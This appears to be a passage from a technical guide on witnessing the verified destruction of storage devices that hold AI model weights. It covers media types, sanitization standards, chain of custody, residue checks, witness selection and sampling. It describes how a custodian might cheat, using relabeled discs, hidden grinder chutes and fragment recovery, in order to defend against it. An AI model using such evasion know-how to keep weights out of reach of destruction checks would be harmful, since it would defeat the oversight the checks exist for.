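Phase-change memory can also keep data that nobody meant to store. Computers that run short of working memory move some of its contents to swap space on another device. Boerger (2020), in *Automatic Erasure of Persistent Storage for Data Security*, notes that some designers use phase-change memory for this. An attacker could put the computer to sleep, remove the module and read it in another machine. If the computer had been running the model, the swap space might contain weights.

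Ordinary working memory is easier to deal with. The NSA manual treats it as sanitized within 60 minutes of losing power, provided that the custodian has also removed any backup batteries. It does not accept this method for memory that keeps its data without power:

| Memory | What holds the data | Method in the NSA manual |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic (DRAM), used as main working memory | Charge that the computer must keep refreshing | Remove power for 60 minutes |
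| Static (SRAM), used inside processors | A circuit that needs constant power | Remove power for 60 minutes |
| Flash | Trapped charge | Disintegrate, or incinerate above 500 °C |
| Magnetic (MRAM) | The direction of a thin magnetic layer | Disintegrate, or incinerate above 500 °C |
| Ferroelectric (FeRAM) | The electric polarization of a crystal | Disintegrate, or incinerate above 500 °C |
| Resistive (RRAM) | The resistance of a thin film | Disintegrate, or incinerate above 500 °C |
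| Phase-change | A glassy or crystalline alloy | Not named, so the general solid-state rule applies |

The 60-minute wait gives data in working memory time to fade. Wei and colleagues mention "cold boot" attacks, in which researchers recovered such data after the power went off. Cooling the chips makes the data last longer, so the witnesses should keep the modules in view and at room temperature for the full hour. The NSA also advises holding down the power button after unplugging the equipment, which drains electricity left in its circuits.

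Witnesses can't tell which kind of memory a module contains from its shape or the slot it came from. Some modules combine working memory with flash and a backup power supply, and copy the contents of the working memory to the flash when the power fails. The witnesses should look up each model number and ask for the manufacturer's statement of volatility. If they can't identify a module, they should have the custodian destroy it as solid-state storage.

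### Products in 2026

Among large phase-change devices, witnesses are most likely to encounter old Optane devices. STMicroelectronics makes new phase-change memory, but builds it into small chips for cars. In February, STMicroelectronics (2026) announced one of these chips, the Stellar P3E, and said its memory is twice as dense as traditional embedded flash. *STマイクロ、AI搭載車載マイコン「Stellar P3E」発表* (森脇, 2026), a Japanese news report, said mass production was planned to start in the fourth quarter of 2026. These chips hold megabytes, so they are not a realistic place to hide a large model.

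Sandisk may bring back larger phase-change devices. It is developing 3D Matrix Memory, and Clarke points out that the design closely resembles 3D XPoint and that a former Optane manager leads the work. Sandisk has not confirmed that the memory uses a phase-change material. The company had made its first chips by August 2026 (Sozinov, 2026, *SanDisk makes first 3D Matrix Memory chips*). Clarke reports that it plans customer samples of up to 64 gigabits, or 8 GB. At 8 GB per chip, the 4-bit weights would need 63 chips, which could fit on a few modules.

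High Bandwidth Flash, which Sandisk and SK Hynix are developing, could make the witnesses' job harder. It stacks flash chips to deliver data much faster. Killian (2026) explains in *SK Hynix And SanDisk Unleash High-Bandwidth Flash To Fix AI Bottlenecks* that it can sit in the same package as an AI processor and hold a model's weights there. According to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*, each stack can hold up to 512 GB, and the first AI devices using it should reach the sample stage in early 2027.

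Four stacks of this flash could hold all 2 TB of the example model. Today's AI processors use working memory that loses its contents when the power is off, so witnesses can clear them by unplugging them and waiting. A processor with this flash inside would keep the weights, so the custodian would have to list it as a storage device and destroy it with the drives.

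## Destroying optical discs and glass storage

The 100 optical discs are the smallest group of devices at the example site, but twenty Blu-ray discs of 100 GB each could hold the whole 2 TB model. Discs are simpler to check than drives because they have no processor or built-in software that could give a false report. Witnesses can read them in a disc drive they bring.

A degausser has no effect on optical discs, because they don't store data magnetically. Most of them can't be overwritten either, since a drive can write to them only once. Witnesses therefore need to see the discs physically destroyed, and the right method depends on where in the disc the data lies.

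### How a disc stores bits

A disc drive shines a laser on a spiral track and measures how much light comes back. Manufacturers use three kinds of data layer:

- **Molded pits.** A factory presses tiny pits into clear plastic and coats them with a thin film of metal, usually aluminum. Light reflected from a pit partly cancels light reflected from the surface around it, so the pit looks dark.
- **A burned layer.** The user's drive heats spots on a blank disc and permanently changes how they reflect light. Recordable CDs and DVDs use an organic dye. Most recordable Blu-ray discs use an inorganic layer, such as films of copper and silicon that mix when heated.
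- **A phase-change layer.** Rewritable discs use alloys like those in phase-change memory, whose glassy and crystalline forms reflect different amounts of light.

The custodian most likely burned the weights onto recordable discs, because pressing discs requires a factory. If the witnesses find pressed discs, they should ask for the stamper, the metal mold that formed the pits, since it holds the same data in relief.

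Scraping the metal film off a pressed disc does not remove the data, because the data is stored as pits in the plastic. A laboratory could coat the plastic with metal again and try to read it. On a burned disc, the data is in a dye or inorganic film, so removing all of that layer removes the data.

### Why NSA has separate rules for CDs

CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs are all 120 mm across and about 1.2 mm thick, but their data lies at different depths.

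| Disc | Where the data lies | Capacity | Discs needed for the 16-bit weights | Discs needed for the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | Just under the label | 0.7 GB | 2,858 | 715 |
| DVD, one layer | In the middle, 0.6 mm from each side | 4.7 GB | 426 | 107 |
| Blu-ray, one layer | 0.1 mm from the side the laser reads | 25 GB | 80 | 20 |
| Blu-ray, three layers | 0.06 to 0.1 mm from the side the laser reads | 100 GB | 20 | 5 |

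NSA's manual allows CDs to be disintegrated, ground, embossed (pressed with a pattern of ridges), or burned to ash above 600 °C. For DVDs and Blu-ray discs, it allows only disintegration with approved equipment or burning to ash above 600 °C.

The manual doesn't explain the difference, but the structure of the discs suggests a reason. On a CD, only a thin coat of lacquer and the label cover the data, so a machine that grinds the label side reaches it almost immediately. The same machine would have to cut through 0.6 mm of plastic on a DVD and about 1.1 mm on a Blu-ray disc, where light grinding would leave the data untouched.

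Because the discs look alike, NSA advises checking the markings on the inner ring, where the drive holds the disc. Anyone who can't easily identify a disc must destroy it as a Blu-ray disc. A dishonest custodian might print "CD" on a Blu-ray disc so that it goes to the grinder and comes out scratched but readable. With only 100 discs, the witnesses can prevent this by having the custodian destroy every disc as if it were Blu-ray.

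### How much data a piece of a disc holds

The data on a Blu-ray disc fills a ring between about 24 mm and 58 mm from the center, with an area of π × (58² − 24²), or about 8,760 mm². By the same calculation as for hard disks, a 2 mm square of a 25 GB layer holds 4 ÷ 8,760 × 25 GB, or about 11 MB. A square of the same size from a 100 GB disc holds about 46 MB across its three layers.

The custodian would need about 11,000 of these larger squares to reassemble the 4-bit version of the model, compared with about 280 from a 24 TB hard disk. Particle size therefore matters less for optical discs than for hard disks.

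Reading the squares would also be awkward. A Blu-ray disc stores data in blocks of 64 kB, and its error correction works on a whole block at a time. One block takes up about 72 mm of track, so a 2 mm square never contains a complete one. A laboratory would have to match up about 36 squares per block or accept the uncorrected errors. The shortest marks are about 0.15 µm long, too small for an ordinary light microscope to show clearly.

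### Inspecting particles and ash

The manual gives no particle size for discs and leaves the details to the equipment list, so the two sides should write the size into their agreement. After disintegration, the witnesses should measure the largest pieces they can find. A sieve helps, but a long sliver can slip through it end first. They should also look for loose film, because the cover of a Blu-ray disc is only 0.1 mm thick and may peel away in flakes. These flakes could carry the data layer and be larger than the surrounding pieces of plastic.

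Burned discs should leave loose ash with no flat pieces. The plastic in most discs softens at around 150 °C, far below the required temperature, so a stack can fuse into a lump that is black on the outside and barely damaged in the middle. The witnesses should have the discs spread out in the furnace and break open any lumps afterward. They can also weigh the remains. A disc weighs about 16 grams, so the ash from 100 discs should weigh far less than their original 1.6 kg. If the furnace had too little air, the remains will be heavier because the plastic will have turned to char instead of burning away.

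Shiny flakes in the ash should be examined, because aluminum melts at about 660 °C and the film from a pressed disc might survive a 600 °C fire with an impression of the pits. The film is less than a tenth of a micrometer thick and would probably crumple as the plastic under it burned, but the witnesses can easily ask for another hour in the furnace.

### Data written inside glass

Some newer archival media would survive that furnace. The best-known is Project Silica, in which Microsoft researchers used extremely short laser pulses to write data inside plates of glass. Each pulse leaves a mark called a voxel, and a microscope reads the marks layer by layer. A plate is 120 mm square and 2 mm thick, according to Dumé (2026), in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years*. The team tested two kinds of glass:

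| | Fused silica | Borosilicate |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per plate | 4.8 TB | 2 TB |
| Layers of data | 301 | 258 |
| Density per cubic millimeter | 1.59 gigabits | 0.678 gigabits |
| Writing speed per second | 25.6 megabits | 18.4 megabits |
| Time to write the 16-bit weights | 7.2 days | 10.1 days |
| Data in a 2 mm cube | 1.6 GB | 0.7 GB |

The capacity of the borosilicate plate comes from *Project Silica* (Black, 2026), a set of slides by the project's research director. One plate of either glass could hold the entire example model, and a fused silica plate could hold two copies. The writing times assume the laser runs at the reported speed without a break. Dumé says the team also wrote with four beams in parallel, which is faster.

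Witnesses are unlikely to come across such plates today. Black reports that the research ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. But laboratories already use lasers of this type, so a state or a large company could write a few plates before a commercial product exists.

Broken glass is easier to read than a broken flash chip because the marks that store its data can be read without surrounding circuits. A fragment's rough surfaces would scatter light, but a laboratory could make them almost invisible by putting the fragment in a liquid that bends light by the same amount as the glass. About 310 cubes of fused silica, each 2 mm across, could hold the 4-bit weights.

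Finer grinding is more effective on glass than on a disk platter, because glass stores data throughout its volume. Halving the width of a platter fragment leaves a quarter of the data on it, while halving the width of a glass cube leaves an eighth. A glass cube 0.1 mm across holds about 200 kB, and one 0.01 mm across holds about 200 bytes.

### Whether a disc furnace would erase glass

Glass can't be burned to ash, but heat can erase the marks that store data in it by letting the surrounding glass relax. The temperature required varies greatly with the type of glass.

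Wei, Wang and colleagues measured this in *Thermal Stability of Type II Modifications by IR Femtosecond Laser in Silica-based Glasses* (2020) while studying sensors for very hot places. They used a laser to write small squares in several glasses. The squares contained fine porous layers that split light according to its polarization, an effect also used in Project Silica's fused silica plates. The researchers then heated the samples for 30 minutes at a time, usually raising the temperature by 50 °C each time, and measured how much of the effect remained after the glass cooled.

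| Glass | Temperature at which the effect was gone |
|---|---|
| Fused silica, depending on purity | About 1,175 to 1,400 °C |
| Silica with 2% to 17% germanium oxide | About 1,200 °C |
| Silica with 7% titanium oxide | 1,025 °C |
| Borosilicate | 650 °C |

In one of the fused silica samples, the effect weakened by only about 10% between 400 °C and 600 °C. Temperatures that turn plastic discs to ash, and the 670 °C that NSA requires for hard disks, would therefore leave a fused silica plate readable. Even among the fused silicas, small amounts of chlorine and water-related impurities lowered the erasure temperature by about 200 °C, so witnesses can't tell from the name of the glass alone how hot the furnace must be.

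The marks that Wei, Wang and colleagues tested in borosilicate glass had lost about 20% of their effect by 600 °C and disappeared at 650 °C. Microsoft's borosilicate plates use a different kind of mark, the phase voxel, which slows light equally whatever its polarization. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's team heated samples with these marks at four temperatures from 440 °C to 500 °C, and the signal gradually weakened. From the rate of decay, the team calculated an activation energy of 3.28 electronvolts, the quantity E in the Arrhenius formula used earlier for flash memory.

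The formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly the marks would age in a hotter furnace. Dumé reports that, according to these tests, the data could still be retrieved after 10,000 years at 290 °C. With E = 3.28 electronvolts, the same aging would take about 56 minutes at 500 °C and about 12 seconds at 600 °C. An hour at 600 °C would correspond to about three million years at 290 °C. The marks would probably not survive that, but the calculation extrapolates 100 °C beyond the hottest test.

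Witnesses can't reliably tell the two glasses apart by eye. If they don't know which one they have, they should assume it is the most heat-resistant kind of fused silica.

### Ceramic films and a new plastic disc

Cerabyte, a German company founded in 2022, stores data in a ceramic film on glass. The film is 10 nanometers thick and the glass 100 micrometers, according to TechPowerUp (2025). A laser makes tiny holes in the film, and a camera reads the pattern. TechSpot reports that each chip holds up to 1 GB, so storing the 16-bit weights would take at least 2,000 chips.

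To demonstrate the chips' toughness, the company put one in boiling salt water and then in a pizza oven at 250 °C, and the data survived both. All About Circuits describes the material as safe up to 300 °C. Witnesses need to know the temperature that destroys the data, but neither report gives it.

Fragments of these chips could be unusually easy to read. Samples that CERN received in 2025 stored data as QR codes. Each code has its own error correction, so a fragment that contains a whole code can be read on its own, unlike a fragment of a Blu-ray disc. CERN openlab's *Evaluation of Cerabyte* describes how staff read the codes with a digital microscope at 500× magnification. A student then wrote software that detects about 18,000 codes per second. However, the film lies on the surface, so grinding might remove it, as it removes the data layer of a CD. The witnesses would have to check that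 the laser had not also marked the glass underneath.

A disc announced in November 2026 looks more like the discs the witnesses already know. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *High-fidelity six-dimensional optical data storage*, wrote data inside a 12 cm disc of doped plastic. They vary the brightness of each mark's fluorescence and the strength and direction of its effect on polarized light. These three properties and the mark's position in three-dimensional space make up the six dimensions. They project that one disc could hold 0.38 petabits, or 47.5 TB, enough for 23 copies of the 16-bit weights.

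The researchers have written 18 GB so far. They tested the closest spacing and the largest number of bits per mark separately. Writing is slow because each mark needs more than five laser pulses. The marks can be rewritten.

The plastic, polyacrylonitrile, should burn in a disc furnace, but with too little air it turns into solid carbon, which is how manufacturers make carbon fiber. Witnesses who find such a disc should insist that it be burned to ash, as with a Blu-ray disc.

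### No accepted method for glass or ceramic

Neither NSA's manual nor NIST's July 2025 draft contains a method for destroying glass or ceramic storage. The manual's rules for optical storage cover only CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and it refers questions about other devices to NSA's research center. In a footnote to the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard say that ceramic and glass storage could be used for long-term preservation but is not widely available. They also acknowledge that effective procedures may not yet exist for emerging media, which may then have to be destroyed.

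Their general definitions do suggest some options. Melting means liquefying the medium, which would erase marks inside glass, but fused silica needs a much hotter furnace than plastic or aluminum does. Disintegration can include dissolving the medium in acid. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves glass, but few sites would want to use such a dangerous acid on a large scale. Pulverizing is the easiest to arrange, despite the draft's general warning against it.

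If the witnesses found glass plates at the example site, they could ask the custodian to grind them to particles of about 0.01 mm and mix the powder. The 4-bit weights would then be spread over at least 2.5 billion particles. Melting the powder afterward would remove the marks. If the two sides prefer to heat whole plates without melting them, the furnace should go well above 1,400 °C, the highest erasure temperature that Wei, Wang and colleagues found. The witnesses should put their own plate of the same glass, marked with a known pattern, in the middle of the load and examine it under a polarizing microscope after it cools. Until the two sides agree on a method, they can keep the plates in a container that both have sealed.

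## Witnessing the destruction step by step

In autumn 2010, a contractor spent five days at a hospital in Brighton, England, to destroy about 1,000 old hard drives. He took at least 252 of them out of the building and sold at least 232 on an auction site, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says £325k fine "sets an example"*. The hospital trust kept the drives in a room with a key-code lock, and staff from its IT provider supervised the contractor most of the time. But nobody logged the drives as they moved through the building or as he destroyed them, and his single certificate for the whole batch listed no serial numbers.

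The thefts were discovered only because buyers reported them. A data recovery company bought four of the drives, and the UK's data protection regulator received assurances that the others were secure. Four months later, a university reported that one of its students had bought more. The trust could not explain how the drives had left the building. It dropped its appeal against a £325,000 fine and paid a discounted £260,000, according to Local Government Lawyer's *NHS trust ends appeal over record ICO fine and pays up*.

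The trust wanted its drives destroyed, but a custodian who wants to keep a model will try hard to get a drive past the witnesses. The witnesses therefore have to follow every device from the shelf to the residue. They need a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record of who held each device, where, and under which seal.

### Agree on the method and the pass mark

Before any device is moved, the two sides write down the destruction method for each type of device, the machine to be used, the largest acceptable particle size, and the furnace temperature and time. They also decide how to handle problems such as a broken seal, a power cut or a device nobody can identify. A sensible default is to treat a device as intact until the witnesses agree that it has passed.

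The agreement makes the later results hard to dispute, although it proves nothing about the drives themselves. If the limit is 2 mm and a 2.4 mm piece turns up, the batch goes through the grinder again. Without a written limit, the custodian can say that 2.4 mm is close enough. Phrases like "shredded to industry standard" or "or equivalent equipment" are a warning sign because the custodian can later interpret them freely. A trial run with blank devices will expose most of the remaining gaps in the agreement.

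These talks may take weeks. The witnesses should ask to disconnect and seal the storage provisionally before the talks begin.

### Seal the storage area

Drives behind a locked door can still be copied over a network. At 200 MB per second, copying the 2 TB file would take less than three hours. The custodian's staff therefore have to shut down the storage and unplug the network cables first. Any content checks can then take place inside the sealed area, on the witnesses' own reader.

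The witnesses next seal the doors, cabinets and any other openings large enough to pass a drive through. A seal should show if someone has been in, though it won't keep a determined person out. Each seal needs a unique number and a photograph. Clear glitter varnish painted across the joint works well because the random pattern of flakes is very hard to reproduce. If each side applies its own seal, neither can secretly replace both.

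The usual way to get past a good seal without breaking it is to take the door off its hinges or come through the ceiling, so the witnesses should also inspect the walls and hinges and leave a camera running inside. If they find a broken seal or a gap in the recording, they have to recount everything in the room and repeat the content checks. An intact seal shows only that nothing was removed after they applied it, so it can't rule out earlier removals.

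### Match the serial numbers and move the devices

The witnesses scan the label of every device and compare it with the custodian's list. They need to check both for listed devices that are missing from the shelf and for devices on the shelf that aren't listed. At 20 seconds each, 12,600 devices take 70 hours, so several teams would work in parallel. If the same serial number appears twice, someone may have copied a label.

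Bringing the degausser and the grinder to the site is safest. Furnaces are usually elsewhere, so the devices have to be transported to them. The witnesses pack a counted number of devices into each container, weigh it, seal it and write the seal number on a packing list. One witness rides with the load. Another waits at the destination with the packing list and photographs of the seals, which should travel separately from the truck. A theft may show up as a wrong seal number, a lighter container or a drive that took much longer than expected.

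In *Media and IT Equipment Destruction* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's information security manual, the country's signals intelligence agency (GCSB) advises agencies to sanitize media before sending them to another location for destruction. At the example site, the custodian could degauss the ordinary hard disks before loading them, in case someone steals one on the way.

### Test the equipment that day

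A certificate from last year doesn't show that a machine works today. Blades wear down, and the custodian may have adjusted the machine since the last inspection. The witnesses should run these tests before the first device goes in:

| Equipment | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Degausser | Measure the field with the witnesses' own meter | The field is below the agreed strength |
| Grinder | Grind ten blank drives sprayed orange, then sieve and weigh the pieces | Some pieces are too large, or some of the orange material is missing |
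| Furnace | Compare its thermometer with the witnesses' sensors | The readings differ |
| Scale | Weigh a certified mass | The reading is outside the agreed tolerance |

The orange drives also test whether everything that enters the grinder comes out where the witnesses can see it. A custodian could have built a second chute that drops some devices into a hidden box while debris from worthless drives falls into the bin. The witnesses should open the grinder's panels and look inside, then feed in a few more orange drives without warning during the day.

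As with the degausser, the witnesses test every machine again after the last device. They keep the test pieces in a sealed bag with the record.

### Feed the devices in view

One witness stands at the opening of the machine and another at the outlet. The operator scans each serial number immediately before the device goes in, because any delay gives someone a chance to swap it. A memory card fits in a closed hand, so operators should wear short sleeves, and a fixed camera should cover the opening from above.

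Witnesses can compare the scan times with the grinder's speed. If it can take 12 flash drives a minute and the log has 40 scans in one minute, someone scanned a pile of labels without feeding the drives into the grinder. A long gap between scans may only mean that the grinder jammed, but the witnesses should be able to find the jam on the video.

At 12 a minute, destroying the 10,000 flash drives takes about 14 hours, or at least two working days with breaks. The Brighton contractor left the building during his breaks. At the example site, the witnesses should stop the machine whenever they leave and seal the opening, the bin and the devices not yet destroyed. A furnace can't be shut down for breaks, so its temperature record has to continue overnight.

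### Weigh what goes in and what comes out

If nothing leaves the machine unseen, the debris should weigh the same as the devices. In practice, some dust sticks to the blades or escapes. The number of devices in a batch determines whether the witnesses can notice one missing. If a batch has n devices of weight w, and the losses make the total uncertain by a fraction t, the uncertainty has to be smaller than one device:

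n × w × t < w, so n < 1 ÷ t

If the total weight is uncertain by 0.5%, a batch must have fewer than 200 devices for the uncertainty to be smaller than the weight of one device. For example, if each flash drive weighs 10 grams, the total weight of 1,000 drives is uncertain by 50 grams, enough to hide five missing drives. The total weight of 100 drives is uncertain by 5 grams, or half a drive.

Weighing is less useful when a furnace is used, because plastic burns away. It also can't detect a dummy of the right weight, so the serial numbers and content checks have to catch those. A custodian who removed the memory chip and handed over the case might keep the model weights while making the drive only a gram or so lighter, which is another reason to open some of the drives first.

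### Inspect and measure the residue

The witnesses empty the bin themselves, spread the debris on trays and look for the largest pieces, including whole memory chips that may have slipped through the cutters. They then sieve the debris. They need to measure every batch because the blades wear, which may make the last batch of the day coarser than the first. If any piece is over the size limit, the whole batch goes back through the cutters.

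New Zealand's manual has a table that bases the handling of debris on particle size. If the particles pass through a screen with openings of 3 mm or less, agencies may treat them as unclassified, even if the original device was top secret. With openings of up to 6 mm, debris from top secret, secret or confidential devices counts as "restricted". GCSB adds that no particle should exceed the stated size in any direction, which rules out long slivers.

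The 3 mm limit is too large for model weights on the newest flash memory. At 37 gigabits per square millimeter, a 3 mm square holds 9 × 37 ÷ 8 = 41.6 GB, so about a dozen squares can hold the 4-bit version of the model. Reading them would be extremely difficult, but the witnesses should still ask for smaller pieces or for incineration.

### Mix the residue, then keep or release it

Mixing the debris hides the fragments that held the weights, but it also prevents witnesses from tracing a suspicious piece to its batch, so they have to finish weighing and measuring first. GCSB warns that normal accounting and auditing stop once a device has been destroyed, so agencies must be sure of the destruction before they record it.

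If the two sides don't fully trust the result, they can keep the mixed debris in a container that both have sealed, but the container then needs a guard for as long as the weights are valuable. Sending the debris to a smelter is more permanent, provided a witness sees it go into the melt. Under the NSA's manual, the remains may leave for disposal or recycling only after a review and a formal decision.

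Nobody involved should profit from intact devices. NHS Surrey, another English health body, had a company destroy its old computers for free in return for the right to sell salvaged materials. In 2012 a member of the public bought one of the computers and found patient records on it. The regulator fined NHS Surrey £200,000 over more than 3,000 records, according to SCL's *Latest Monetary Penalty* (2013). The agreement let the company sell only materials salvaged after it had destroyed the hard drives, but a company paid this way has little reason to spend time on destruction.

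### Sign the record

Every witness signs the record at the end of each day, while memories are fresh, and takes a copy. A witness with doubts should write them next to the signature. The parties can also publish a hash of the day's record, as the custodian did with the weights, so that nobody can change an entry later without the others noticing.

A simpler alternative is to let the custodian destroy the devices alone and send a certificate for each one. In their July 2025 draft for NIST, Chandramouli and Hibbard list the details that a full certificate should include. The table compares what those details are worth in each case:

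| Details on the certificate | Signed by the custodian alone | With witnesses present |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model, serial number and property number | Staff can copy them from a drive they kept | Witnesses scan the device as it goes in |
| Type of medium and where the device came from | From the custodian's records | Witnesses inspect the device and check its contents |
| Method, technique, and tool with its version | A statement about what happened | Witnesses test the tool and see it run |
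| How someone verified the result | An employee's judgment | Witnesses measure the residue |
| Destination afterward | A statement of intent | Witnesses seal the container or follow it to the smelter |
| Name, position, contact details and signature of the person who checked, with date and place | Someone to hold responsible | Several people with different employers |

A certificate signed only by the custodian still has some value, because it names a person who may face prosecution for lying and investigators can compare it with a drive that surfaces later. Investigators could not make that comparison in Brighton, because the certificate listed no serial numbers and was equally consistent with the destruction of 1,000 drives or 748.

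The draft's list omits seal numbers, weights, temperatures and equipment tests, so the witnesses have to add them. GCSB's recommended destruction register includes the operator, witnesses, facility, method, date, classification and serial number.

### Who should witness

Government rules on supervision are mostly about security clearance. In New Zealand, at least one person cleared to the level of the device must supervise its handling up to the point of destruction and make sure the destruction succeeds. Especially sensitive items, which GCSB's manual calls accountable material, need two such people, who must both sign a destruction certificate and complete the register. GCSB also forbids agencies from outsourcing the supervision of top secret or accountable material to a private company.

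The NSA (2017) policy on handling storage media required the record to name at least two people who had verified the result, but the people who carried out the destruction could count toward the two. NSA reissued the policy in 2023.

Such rules suit an agency that wants its own secrets destroyed, but at the example site, a second signature adds little if both signers work for the custodian. Suppose the custodian has a 10% chance of persuading any one witness to look away. With three independent witnesses, the chance of persuading all of them is 0.1%. If all three depend on the custodian for their next contract, it may be close to 10%.

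Witnesses with opposed interests are even more convincing. Under a treaty, one might come from a rival state, one from an international body and one from a country friendly to the custodian. After a court order, they could come from the regulator, the party that brought the case and an independent laboratory. The rival has a strong motive to look for a missing drive, and the friendly witness to challenge a false accusation. If both sign the same record, outsiders have good reason to believe it.

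A hostile witness can refuse to sign anything, which is another reason to set exact pass marks. A witness who objects then has to point to a seal, a weight or a measurement. The custodian may pay for the work, but should pay into a fund that somebody else controls.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states reject proposed inspectors. The inspecting body sends every member state the inspectors' names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications, and each state replies in writing to say whether it accepts them, according to *General Rules of Verification*. A custodian could reasonably demand a similar right to keep out spies and competitors. The two sides should limit the number of refusals, because the custodian might otherwise reject every inspector who understands flash memory.

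### Working without learning the weights

New Zealand solves the secrecy problem by choosing supervisors who are allowed to see the data. This won't work for a rival state's engineer, but almost no step in the procedure requires reading the weights. A witness can scan a label, check a seal and weigh a container without connecting the device to anything. Only the content checks read the data, and they need the precautions described earlier, such as reading small blocks and grinding up the reader afterward.

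The witnesses' own equipment is a bigger worry for the custodian, because a field meter or camera could contain a hidden radio or memory card. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors use "approved equipment", which FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines as devices that the inspecting body has certified. At the example site, both sides could inspect two identical meters, pick one at random to use and take the other apart. Any instrument that enters the storage area would stay there until the work ends.

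Residue samples can leak data too, since a single fragment of dense flash may hold gigabytes. The witnesses should measure fragments on site and take samples away only if a degausser or furnace has already erased them. They could also agree to confidentiality rules, with penalties for breaking them. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the Convention has an annex on protecting confidential information, with the same legal force as the treaty.

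### How inspectors witness the destruction of chemical weapons

States already have procedures for watching a suspicious party destroy something valuable. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch.

A state first declares the quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of each storage site and a detailed inventory. From then on, it may move weapons out of storage only to destroy them. Under the part of the treaty's verification annex reproduced in FAS's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, the state may maintain the weapons but may not replace the chemical or the body of a munition. At the example site, the equivalent would be a ban on swapping drives or their parts after the custodian has handed over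 the list.

The state chooses the method of destruction, except that it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. It must give the inspectors drawings of the plant and figures for its flow rates, temperatures, pressures and expected efficiency. Preparation follows a fixed schedule:

- At least 270 days before destruction starts, the OPCW's staff send the state a draft inspection plan.
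- At least 240 days before, they visit the plant, with no more than 15 people for no more than five days.
- At least 180 days before, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, should finish reviewing the plan.
- At least 60 days before, inspectors get access to install and test their equipment and carry out a final engineering review.

At the storage site, inspectors count the weapons and use seals that will show if anyone removes stock during the count. They choose which items to examine. They can also put a unique, tamper-evident tag on a shell or container, which must then be sampled before destruction operations end. The state gives the inspectors at least four hours' written notice of each shipment to the destruction plant. The notice lists the types and quantities, the expected departure and arrival times, the means of transport and whether any tagged items are on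 board. The inspectors check the shipment's inventory again on arrival, before any of it is destroyed.

Inspectors may be at the plant for the whole period of active destruction. According to OPCW, they have the right to verify seven things, in person and with instruments. Most have a close equivalent at the example site:

| What chemical weapons inspectors verify | Equivalent for storage devices |
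|---|---|
| Receipt of weapons at the plant | Seals, count and weight of each container on arrival |
| The temporary holding area and what is in it | The sealed cage next to the grinder or furnace |
| The type and quantity being destroyed | Serial numbers scanned as devices go in |
| The process of destruction | Magnetic field, video or furnace temperature |
| The end product | Particle size, ash or melted metal |
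| The mutilation of metal parts | Bent platters and crushed cases |
| The integrity of the process and of the whole plant | No hidden chutes, exits or unexplained gaps |

The inspectors also monitor the chemical analysis of samples during destruction and can receive samples of their own. They may use the plant's routine operating data if someone can authenticate it. By the same rule, a custodian's furnace log would be acceptable only with safeguards against editing. When a phase of destruction ends, the inspectors inventory what left storage and check what remains. The OPCW's staff then confirm the state's declaration of the quantity destroyed.

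### Where the comparison fails

The treaty's system relies on the fact that a ton of nerve agent cannot be in two places at once. If inspectors count the right number of full shells and the seals are intact, they know that none of that stock has left. Witnesses who find the right number of drives with the right contents still cannot tell whether someone has copied them, because copying a drive does not change its mass, serial number or data.

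Partial destruction also achieves much less with a file than with weapons. The treaty requires states to destroy 1% of the most dangerous category of weapons within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. Each stage shrinks a state's stock, but a custodian who has destroyed 45% of the devices may still have the complete file, so another party has little reason to offer concessions in return for each stage.

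A custodian with one hidden copy of the weights needs only a cable and a few hours to make as many more as they like, whereas a state secretly rebuilding a stock of chemical weapons would need chemicals, a plant and time, all of which might attract attention.

Long notice periods are therefore more dangerous for weights than for weapons. Even the four hours before a shipment would be enough to copy the 2 TB file, and 270 days of planning would give the custodian time to copy it more than 2,000 times. Disconnecting and sealing the storage before the talks start removes that opportunity, but any copies made earlier would still exist.

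## Why the witnesses must choose the sample

The custodian destroys every device on the list, all 12,600 at the example site. Sampling determines only which devices get the checks that are too slow or expensive to do on every one. The slow check before destruction compares a drive's contents with the hash tree. At the grinder, the witnesses may open a drive to see whether its chips match the manufacturer's records, and afterward they may send some of the residue to a laboratory.

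A bad drive is one that would fail such a check, for example a blank that the custodian has put in place of a drive that holds the weights. The blank is harmless, but it means the original is still somewhere else.

Quick checks catch some of these substitutions, so every device should get them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US nuclear research center, sorts inspections by the kind of cheating they can detect. Counting shows whether an item is missing, and checking serial numbers and seals shows which one. Weighing can detect tampering and some substitutions. Detecting the rest requires a full measurement, which at the example site means reading the drive or opening it.

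### The chance of finding a bad drive

Suppose D of N drives are bad and the witnesses check n of them, chosen at random. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − D, n) of them contain only good drives. The witnesses miss every bad drive if they happen to draw one of those samples, so:

chance of finding at least one bad drive = 1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

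A simpler formula gives almost the same answer. Each bad drive has an n ÷ N chance of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all D of them is about (1 − n ÷ N)^D. With 10,000 flash drives, ten of them bad, and 300 checks, this is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the witnesses would find a bad drive only about 26% of the time.

| Bad drives among 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
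|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6% | 7,764 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,588 |
| 50 | 78% | 581 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |

Nuclear inspectors rearrange the simpler formula to calculate how many items to check. If β is the acceptable chance of missing every bad item, then n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)). For ten bad drives and β = 5%, this gives 2,589 drives, one more than the exact answer. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the formula never overshoots by more than three items in the cases that matter to inspectors.

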